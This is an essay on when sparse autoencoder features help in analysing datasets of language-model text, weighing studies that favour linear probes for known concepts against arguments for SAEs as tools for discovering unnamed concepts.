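# When sparse autoencoder features are worth their cost in dataset analysis

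## What dataset analysis asks, and how sparse features answer it

Dataset analysis means finding out what a large collection of texts contains. In language model research, the texts are usually training data or a model's replies, and the aim is to learn about the model, such as what its training taught it or how its behaviour differs from another model's. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that can help by turning a language model's internal numbers into a long list of features. Each feature ideally stands for one property of the text, such as a mention of dogs or a sarcastic tone. Researchers developed SAEs for language models to look inside the models. Using them to analyse datasets is newer, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth the effort.

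Tulu 3 is a language model whose developers published its fine-tuning examples, each a prompt with a reply for the model to imitate. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched 10,000 of these examples for accidental patterns that the model might have learned. At a minute each, a person would need about 170 hours to read them all, and by the end would hardly remember what had been common at the start. A search engine is also poorly suited to the task, because it is hard to write a query for a pattern nobody expected.

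The hard part of counting a word in a dataset is knowing which word to count. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins by chance asked colleagues to include the word. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch. Staff later found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 too, where a search for the word would have found them.

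Once an analyst has the word, or a concept such as flattery, the task is detection, which means finding the texts that have it. A standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a language model's internal numbers. The analyst runs texts that have the concept and texts that lack it through the model, then fits a weight to each of the model's numbers, often by logistic regression, so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. For a new text, the analyst converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present. Somebody must name the concept and label some examples before the analyst can fit a probe.

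In exploration, the analyst starts with a question and a set of texts, and looks for concepts that answer the question. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) base a defence of SAEs on the difference between exploration, where concepts are the output, and detection, where they are the input. A familiar concept can still be unknown in their sense. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it is what makes people click on a headline.

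The unknown concept is still sometimes exotic. Dolci is an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, each a prompt with one reply that training should favour and one that it should discourage. Goodfire's page *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the dataset contains a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The favoured reply writes out the scene, and the other politely declines. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of search, so it has reason to pick colourful examples, but a tester probably wouldn't have thought to list this one. The research paper behind the page, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), asks whether developers can inspect such data before training and decide, concept by concept, what the model may learn from it.

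### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. The activation depends on the text before the token as well as the token itself, so it can carry information about grammar, topic, tone, or who is speaking. This information can't be read directly from the individual numbers, because each number tends to respond to many unrelated things.

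The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes as the assumptions behind SAE design. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, roughly one per concept. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more of these directions than the activation has entries. This is possible because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for very many more at nearly right angles. The slight overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. This picture may be too simple. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 SAE studies, cites work that looks for structure in whole subspaces and curved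 surfaces instead of single directions.

An SAE tries to recover the directions and to say which of them are in play on a given token. It does so in two steps. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a longer list *a*:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. Each row of W_enc is a pattern, and the encoder measures how strongly *x* matches it. The function σ often replaces negative values with zero, so a poor match gives an entry of zero in *a*. Each entry of *a* is one feature, and a feature is active on a token when its entry is above zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. If only features 42 and 977 are active, at strengths 3.0 and 1.2, then the reconstruction x̂ is 3.0 times column 42 plus 1.2 times column 977, plus the offset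 b_dec.

For training data, researchers run ordinary text through the language model and save the activations at one layer, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes for a large collection of web text. They then adjust the SAE to make a loss as small as possible. A common form of it is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ pushes more features to zero and makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty has a side effect, which is that it also shrinks the features that ought to be active. Many recent SAEs therefore drop it and keep only the *k* strongest features on each input, setting the rest to zero. Another variant spreads the allowance over a batch of inputs, so that a token with a lot going on can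 use more features than a plain one.

The full set of features that an SAE learns is its dictionary, which has more features than the activation has entries. Ordinary autoencoders, by contrast, compress their input through a narrow middle layer. If superposition holds, the activation carries more concepts than it has entries, so a dictionary no wider than the activation could not give each concept its own feature. Peng and colleagues offer the intuition that a collection of texts may span a huge number of concepts, while any one sentence contains very few. The sparsity constraint makes the extra width useful. Without it, a wide enough network could copy the activation through, which would reconstruct it perfectly but leave nothing in the middle layer that a person could interpret.

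Nobody specifies which concepts a sparse autoencoder should learn. This makes it attractive for exploration, because the dictionary of features exists before anyone has a question. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the features match some intended structure. Researchers have observed that features often look like human concepts, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

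### From a feature to a label

A newly trained feature has an index but no label. To find out what it stands for, one can collect texts on which it is active and look for what they share. With tens of thousands of features, this is too much work to do by hand, so Jiang and colleagues use a language model. They give it ten texts on which the feature is active, with the activating tokens marked, and ten on which it is inactive, and ask for the most specific and concise property that the first group has and the second lacks. The answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the feature's label.

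Their dictionary has 65,536 features, of which an average of 121 (under 0.2%) are active at a time. Goodfire trained it on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using a million chat conversations. Some labels describe concrete things, such as silver, copper or bronze as materials. Others describe details that readers would barely notice, such as the word "the" before a general or abstract noun, or how a text proceeds rather than what it is about, such as hypothetical scenarios that set up a later step. Only 61,521 of the features have labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the others may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, so a search for harmful content using the labeled features may miss some of it.

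A label is a guess based on about twenty texts, so it can be wrong or too broad. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) checks labels by giving a second language model only the label and a new text, and asking it to predict whether the feature will be active on that text.

### From a document to a row of properties

To analyse a dataset, one passes each document through a language model, called the reader model, and applies the SAE to the activation on every token. The reader model need not have written the documents. Llama 3.3 70B can process replies by Grok or GPT-5, or text by people, and the features describe the text as the reader model represents it. A feature is useful for sorting documents if it is active on those that have the property of interest and inactive on the others, whether or not Llama uses it in its computations, which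 would matter to someone studying Llama's inner workings.

A document of 500 tokens yields 500 lists of feature values, which have to be combined into one. Jiang and colleagues take each feature's highest value across all the tokens, and the resulting vector is the document's SAE embedding. For counting, they then replace each value with a 1 if the feature is active in the document and a 0 if not.

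Suppose a dictionary had only four features, with the labels "dogs", "sleep", "affection" and "first-person speaker", and the dataset consisted of two documents of three tokens each, "The dog slept" and "I love dogs". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Document | Token or step | Dogs | Sleep | Affection | First-person speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
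| A | dog | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | slept | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A | **Maximum** | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A | **Binarised** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | I | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | love | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| B | dogs | 2.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | **Maximum** | 2.4 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| B | **Binarised** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dog feature is weakly active on "slept" because the activation there still reflects the word before it. Taking the maximum drops this weaker value and keeps the 2.1. In the binarised rows, dogs occur in both documents and each of the other properties occurs in one.

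For the 10,000 Tulu examples and the real dictionary, the same procedure fills a table of 10,000 rows and 65,536 columns, about 655 million cells, and nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. An analyst can then explore the dataset by doing arithmetic on the columns. This can show which features are more frequent in one set of documents than in another, or which two occur together more often than expected by chance, and the analyst can read the labels of the top results. An analyst who cares about tone but not topic can also use the labels to select columns.

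Taking the maximum means that a document that mentions a dog once can get the same value as one that mentions dogs on every line. Two of the paper's authors, posting as Nick and Lily, had published an earlier account of the project online, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*. When a reader there asked about the choice, they replied that they cared most about how strongly a property appears at its strongest point in a text, and that they had not looked thoroughly into other ways of combining tokens. They thought a different method would be better for telling a single slip from a constant habit.

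### Dense embeddings and the simpler tools

Some SAEs work on dense embeddings of whole texts instead of on tokens. A dense embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Much as with activations, the individual entries have no readable meaning, because each concept is spread over many entries and each entry contributes to many concepts. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on the dense embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Each embedding had 1,536 entries, and the dictionaries they focused on had between 3,072 and 9,216 features, two to six times as many. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use the same design to find what predicts an outcome such as clicks on a headline.

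With one vector per text, there is no maximum to take over tokens, and an SAE of this size can learn its dictionary from the dataset under study. Its features are therefore specific to that dataset. Among those that Movva and colleagues obtained from speeches in the US Congress, one stands for postal reform and another for a person named Katie or Kathryn. A token-level dictionary like Goodfire's is general and reusable, but its features come from the text it was trained on, which in Goodfire's case was chat. A dense embedding also compresses the text into one vector before the SAE processes it, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that very specific properties, confined to a few tokens, may disappear at that stage.

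Dense embeddings can also be explored in a much simpler way, through embedding clustering, where the analyst groups documents whose embeddings lie close together and then names each group. The other simple tool is LLM-written categories, where a language model reads samples of the data and proposes the properties, themes or differences it finds.

Neither of these methods needs a dictionary, a reader model or tens of thousands of labels, and both can return concepts that nobody named in advance. An SAE therefore has to be compared with them as well as with the linear probe, to see on which tasks it finds more than the simpler methods, or finds the same things with fewer resources.

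## The sceptics' case: simpler methods win when the concept is known

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. Researchers have mostly scored SAEs on how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, but a dictionary can do well on both without being useful. Sceptics want a practical result instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argues that if SAEs do isolate a model's concepts, they should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. The paper tests them on detecting known concepts, where success is easy to measure and linear probes are a strong baseline.

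Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help when labelled texts are scarce. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has about 3,500 weights to fit, one for each number in the activation. With only twenty labelled texts, many settings of those weights perfectly separate the texts with the concept from those without it, and most of these settings depend on incidental properties of the texts. If an SAE has a feature for the concept, a probe on the SAE's features needs to do little more than select that one.

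### What the features can and cannot add

An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so they can't hold any information about the text that the activation lacks. The reconstruction comes from the features and can't hold more than they do. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. For a concept C, an activation x, its features a and the reconstruction x̂,

I(C; x̂) ≤ I(C; a) ≤ I(C; x)

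where I(C; x) is the amount by which knowing x reduces the uncertainty about whether C is present.

Real SAEs lose some of the information in the original activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on SAE reconstructions generally performed slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations. The loss probably matters most when the dictionary has no feature for the concept, because the probe then has to combine features that represent other things.

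However, the inequality limits the best possible classifier, and a linear probe trained on limited data falls short of that. Suppose one number in the activation is strongly positive in angry texts and strongly negative in joyful ones, and an analyst wants to detect strong emotion of either kind. A linear probe on that number fails because its score can only rise in one direction. An SAE could have one feature for each end of the scale, and a linear probe on those features could add them up.

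*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) shows how large this effect could be in theory. If a model represents a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time, a nonlinear method could recover them from an activation of about 920 numbers, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical activation has around 4,000. So SAE probes could in principle beat linear probes, either because they need fewer examples or because the encoder is nonlinear, but it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

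### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each labelled with answers to a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether the text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the layer 20 activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.

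To build an SAE probe, they converted this activation into features and compared each feature's average value in the two classes of training texts. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference and fitted a logistic regression to those. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. They compared the SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activation. Ordinary logistic regression, the standard linear probe, was most often the best of the five.

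The measure was the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

With several SAE probes and over a hundred tasks, some SAE probes will beat the other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated an analyst who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the five rival methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in AUC is what the analyst gains from having SAE probes as an option. This procedure needs validation data that resembles the test data. Two conditions lacked such data, so for those they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

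| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 training texts | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of texts have the concept | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
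| Label noise | Up to half of the training answers flipped | Direct | Worse on average |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts, on 8 tasks | Direct | Often worse |

They repeated every condition but the last on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage. Eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 showed a slight upward trend over time, too small to be statistically significant.

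One failure under covariate shift involved a single feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test texts, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature does not activate on the French phrase. An analyst who used this feature to count mentions of living rooms in a multilingual dataset would count only the English ones.

Two of the authors had earlier been more hopeful. In a post under the names Subhash and Josh, they reported that SAE probes beat the best alternative in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training texts. The figure rose above 60% when many of the training labels were wrong. They later added a notice to the post saying that their results had become substantially more negative. Even taking the original figures at face value, SAE probes would help only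 an analyst who could tell in advance when they would win. The toolkit comparison tests this, and the validation data did not identify those cases well enough to raise the average.

### Using every token

The probes in the main experiment used only the last token, while an SAE embedding takes each feature's maximum over all tokens. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes using this maximum slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested 60 of their datasets again, this time using the maximum over tokens.

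When the SAE probes used features from the whole text, their share of wins against last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the comparison was no longer even, because the last-token probes still had only a single activation. The data processing inequality doesn't apply here, since features from 500 tokens can easily contain information that the last activation lacks.

Taking the maximum of each raw activation entry is a poor way to even things up, because the highest value of a single entry has no readable meaning. The researchers instead trained a probe with two sets of weights. One set determines how much each token counts, and the other scores each token for the concept. The result is a weighted average of the scores:

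score = Σ_t softmax_t(x_t · q) (x_t · v)

Here x_t is the activation on token t, q and v are the two sets of weights, and the softmax turns the relevance values into proportions that add up to one. When this probe was added to the competing methods, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%, because most of their apparent advantage had come from access to more tokens.

The same imbalance may explain some of the positive results elsewhere. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. Their SAE probes used all the features, pooled over tokens and binarised, while the ordinary probe used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried binarising the pooled features, their SAE probes got worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two studies differ in so many ways that their results need not contradict each other. They call for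 a study that keeps the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same and varies only how the probe is built.

### Finding faults in datasets

Dataset analysts want more from a probe than accuracy. An SAE probe consists of features that a person can look up, and the most promising results in both the post and the paper came from looking them up.

CoLA is a widely used collection of English sentences, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature from the largest dictionary was active on ungrammatical text. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at sentences that activated the feature but were labelled grammatical, and many were plainly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25%. That figure may be too high, since Subhash and Josh noticed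 that the verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt, and an earlier check by human judges found 13% disagreement.

In a second dataset, the task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. One feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well by checking the last character. The feature's label mentioned statistical and numerical data, so the researchers had to look at the texts on which the feature was active to discover this.

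The researchers could also make both discoveries with logistic regression, which weakens them as evidence for SAEs. For CoLA, they listed the sentences that an ordinary probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical but that CoLA labelled grammatical. Most of these were ungrammatical too, and the tobacco sentence was again among them. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

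This shows that SAEs weren't necessary for either discovery. It is weaker evidence about which method an analyst should start with, because in both cases the researchers already knew from the SAE that there was something to find. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede two advantages to the SAE. Public tools supply labels and example texts for its features, whereas the researchers had to improvise the equivalent for a probe. An SAE also lists cues separately, while a probe combines them into a single score, in which the strongest cue can hide the second and third.

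On CoLA, all the methods were about equally accurate on the full set of sentences. On the sentences that were apparently mislabelled, however, the single feature did better than a probe with 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. Subhash and Josh think this is because the single feature, which was learned without CoLA's labels, can't adapt to mistakes in the training data.

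The DeepMind team had a similar experience when preparing to train probes on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the best features for telling them apart was active on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other differences in format before running their experiments. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand.

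### Harmful requests in disguise

The experiments that followed are the most direct test of whether features generalise better than probes. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick the model into complying. They made some requests harmless by adding instructions, such as to say only how many words the request contains. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and added instructions that did not appear in training.

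A linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds of request, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes on five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar requests, but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a probe on few features to rely on the essential concept rather than accidental cues. They also retrained their SAEs on chat data, in case the original training data had included too little of it. This improved the results, but the linear probe was still better. The results contributed to the team's decision to make SAE research a lower priority.

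Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers in general are more robust when they depend on few concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's concepts. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argued, a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than one that uses the whole activation. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have been content with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but that a clear gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concept.

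The dispute over the reason for the gap matters a great deal for understanding what SAEs reveal about a model's inner workings. It matters less for counting harmful requests in a dataset, because the linear probe would give a better count whatever the reason.

### Choosing a feature by its label

In these experiments, the researchers used labelled examples to choose the features, but an analyst who searches a dictionary for a concept often has only the features' labels to go by. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept was the published label of an SAE feature, and the benchmark measured how well that feature detected the concept.

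The SAE's average AUC was 0.695. It rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels and picked whichever feature best separated some labelled examples. Much of the problem, then, was that the labels described the features poorly, and the dictionary often had a better feature for the concept under another label. But an analyst with labelled examples can also use them without an SAE. The best detector in the benchmark, also among the simplest, subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, then scores a new text by how far its activation extends in the resulting direction.

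*AxBench* also tested steering, which means making a model include a concept in its replies. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) contest part of this in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. Their features came close to a fine-tuning method from *AxBench*, but not to prompting. Steering has little to do with dataset analysis, but the result supports the suspicion that the feature labels limited the SAEs' performance. Their method again requires people to have named the concepts first.

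### Where the comparison stands

A fair criticism of the tests on the 113 tasks is that all the main probes used layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues chose because the rival methods did best there. A model may represent one concept most cleanly at layer 10 and another at layer 30. At a layer that represents the concept poorly, a linear probe can still combine thousands of weak signals, while an SAE probe with 16 features has far fewer to combine. A fairer test would select the layer separately for each method and task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) runs the same tasks at every layer, but it compares a relative of the SAE with the model's individual neurons, so it doesn't show how SAE probes would compare with the rival methods in such a test.

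The newer evidence still favours the sceptics. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, whose theory allows for SAEs to outperform raw activations, found that probes on SAE features never beat probes on raw activations across eight text datasets. They attribute this to the dictionaries that SAEs learn. In simulations where they knew the true concept directions, the SAEs' directions were often substantially wrong, and a better way of computing the features from the same dictionary didn't help. With the true dictionary, recovery was almost perfect. An older, slower form of dictionary learning did beat raw activations on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The problem may therefore be current SAEs rather than sparse features in general, but the older method also learned poor dictionaries when there were many concepts.

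Defenders of SAEs reply that all these tests concern known concepts. For such concepts, it is fairly clear that an analyst who can label some examples should start with a linear probe, and should let it use every token if the evidence may be anywhere in the text. A few examples can be enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe to detect spam, using one to ten spam emails. Training with 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and subtler ones may need more examples. But ordinary texts are usually plentiful, so a few instances of a newly discovered pattern may be enough to train a probe that finds the rest.

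## The case for sparse features as a tool of discovery

In every probing and steering test described so far, the researchers named the concept before they began. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (June 2025) that this explains the poor results, and that SAEs remain powerful tools for finding concepts nobody has named. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a revised version as a position paper in 2026. Much of their evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method the same five people developed to find predictors of an outcome.

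The argument has five steps:

1. The negative results come from tasks in which the concept is an input.
2. In exploration, the concept is the output.
3. Probes and similar tools can act on a concept, but they can't list candidates.
4. An SAE supplies a list of candidates that is both large and easy to search.
5. An analyst can check each candidate against the data afterwards, so an unreliable feature does less harm than it would in detection.

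### Two questions about headlines

The website Upworthy used to show randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and record how many clicked. An analyst with these data might want to know which headlines mention a protest. The analyst already knows the concept, so they can use a probe or simply ask a language model about each headline. An SAE trained on the headlines has a feature labelled "protests or actions of dissent". But the feature also activates on "This May Be the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", which need not be about a protest, so a count based on the feature could easily be wrong.

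The analyst might instead want to know what makes people click. Movva and colleagues started with 288 features learned from the headlines themselves. Using 8,800 pairs of headlines, they selected the 20 features that best predicted which headline in a pair got more clicks, and a language model labeled each feature. A second language model then judged whether each headline in 4,400 new pairs had each labeled property. Fifteen of the 20 properties still predicted clicks when tested together. Surprise and embarrassment were associated with more clicks, and questions to the reader with fewer. The method found the link with embarrassment without anyone having to suspect it beforehand.

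Peng and colleagues point to two other successes of this kind. In one, researchers traced features inside a language model and found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of verse that ended in that word. In the other, comparing two sizes of the OLMo 2 model with SAEs showed that the larger one gave more probability to archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

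### Whether the negative results fit the pattern

Most of them do, including those from a third task besides probing and steering, removing a model's knowledge of biosecurity.

One part of the sceptics' work fits this argument less neatly. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered that full stops distinguished ChatGPT's texts, a concept nobody had named in advance, and an ordinary probe led to it as well. In this small test of discovery, the SAE did no better than the probe. A probe can therefore produce a candidate, though its single score tends to yield only one, while the SAE in the headline study yielded 20.

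The two sets of results also come from very different tests. The negative results come from more than a hundred detection tasks with known answers, and the researchers worked hard to make the simple methods strong. There are only a few studies behind the positive results, and for the headlines nobody has a complete list of what there was to find. Some of the contrast between known and unknown concepts may therefore be due to more lenient testing on the unknown ones.

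### Other ways to get a list of candidates

Even if probes can't list candidates, embedding clustering and language models can, so they are the relevant alternatives to the SAE here. Movva and colleagues ran one clustering method and two methods that use language models to propose concepts on the same headlines. Each produced 20 candidates, but fewer of them passed the check than of the SAE's.

Competing methods have improved since the 2025 paper. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) paired two language model agents. The first is given a summary of the dataset and some sample texts, and proposes a hypothesis. The second chooses how to measure it and runs the statistical tests, and the first then uses the results to revise or drop the hypothesis. Across their datasets, the agents found two to four times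 as many statistically significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs. On a headline task, predictions based on the agents' hypotheses were right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for HypotheSAEs. But that task had fewer than 1,000 examples, which may be too few for an SAE that has to learn its dictionary from the data.

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) replaced the dictionary with a database. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma-2-9B and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around its token. To interpret a new activation, a language model agent retrieves the most similar stored ones, reads their texts and names the theme they share. It then averages the relevant activations to get a direction for that theme, removes that direction from the new activation, and searches again with what is left. The agent can then find weaker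 themes after removing the dominant one.

They tested the agent on 200 Wikipedia passages and 200 summaries of US congressional bills, asking for five concepts per passage. The agent's concepts covered more of a passage's main themes than the five from a large public SAE. They conclude that an SAE may be little more than a "lossy database" of its training data.

This challenge to SAEs in dataset analysis is weaker than it looks. Every method was given the average activation over a passage, but the SAE had been trained on the activations of single tokens. The database also had too little legal text at first to describe the bills, so the researchers added some, whereas an SAE would need retraining to gain similar coverage. Most importantly, the task was to say what one passage is about, which an analyst could learn by reading it. The hard part of exploring a dataset is finding what matters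 across thousands of passages.

### Large and searchable

At that scale, an SAE can score many candidates on every document with little compute. In the headline study, one pass through the SAE gave the values of all 288 features for a headline. A language model would have to make about five million decisions to judge the 17,600 training headlines for 288 properties. Movva and colleagues needed language model annotations for only the 20 candidates left after selection. Nick and Lily similarly argue for using SAEs on model data because earlier methods based on language models are hard to scale.

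There is a second advantage, which I think gives the argument its best support against language model agents.

An agent's proposals start from what is plausible under the language model's prior, and Sengupta and colleagues rely on this to narrow the search. An SAE learns its features without information about the outcome, so an implausible predictor has the same chance as an obvious one, provided the dictionary has a feature for it.

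The list is not entirely neutral, because the analyst chooses its length. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, a dictionary of 16 features might have one for any mention of price, while a dictionary of 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. They used 288 features for headlines and 4,096 for congressional speeches, choosing the sizes by how well the features predicted the outcome on validation data.

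A long list also produces more coincidences. If none of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's dictionary had anything to do with an outcome, about 3,300 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), an economics paper, generates hypotheses by training an SAE on outside text, and tests them with statistical methods designed for very large numbers of hypotheses.

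### Checking a candidate afterwards

Peng and colleagues concede that a feature may fail to activate on some headlines that contain its concept. They argue that this matters less in exploration, because the analyst can go back to the texts and test the concept directly. An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 headlines mention a protest, and that 20% of those become hits, compared with 10% of the rest. Two imperfect protest features are each active on 250 headlines:

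| | Actual mentions of a protest | Better feature | Worse feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines picked out | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Of these, about a protest | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Hits among headlines picked out | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Hits among all others | 10% | 10.3% | 10.5% |

The better feature misses 300 of the 500 protest headlines, so it would be a poor detector. But it shows a gap of nearly eight percentage points, which is large enough to notice. Once the analyst has the candidate "mentions a protest", a language model can annotate all 10,000 headlines, which reveals the full gap of ten points. The worse feature shows a gap of only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, so the analyst never thinks to check for protests.

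The check can therefore correct for a weak feature only after the feature's concept has been shortlisted. A concept can also be missed because the dictionary has no feature for it or because its feature has a bad label. Movva and colleagues had a language model write ten labels for each of 20 features from restaurant reviews. For one feature, the best label, about disputes over bills or refunds, predicted the rating, but the worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem, did not. An analyst with only the worst label would have rejected the candidate and missed a real pattern.

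For the headlines, a model that predicted clicks from the full dense embeddings had an AUC 0.08 higher than one that used all 288 features. The gap roughly measures how much click-predicting information the features lost. This loss happened before anyone selected a candidate, and the later check could not reveal what was missing.

False finds are easier to catch, as the five rejected headline candidates show, but some get through. In speeches from the Congress of 2005 to 2007, HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, and the result held on fresh speeches. Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase is used mainly by whichever party has the majority, and 95% of the speeches in their data came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. The fresh speeches couldn't reveal this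 because they came from the same period. The clustering method also identified requests for unanimous consent as a sign of a Republican speaker, so the error isn't specific to SAEs. Data scientists rejected 20% to 25% of the hypotheses that earlier methods had accepted, compared with under 5% of the agents' hypotheses.

One remedy is to control for the confounder when selecting features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to do this, which is simple because the selection step works with any statistical model. But the researcher has to specify what to control for, which for the speeches means already suspecting that the majority matters. Sengupta and colleagues' agents proposed that possibility on their own.

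The annotations used for checking can be wrong too. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and missed effects were more common than false positives. Errors were most common for results close to the threshold of significance. Today's models are more capable, but a model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. Using 100 human labels was better for avoiding false positives than using 100,000 from a language model. An analyst with a surprising candidate would therefore benefit from labeling a small sample by hand before announcing it.

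### How sharp the division is

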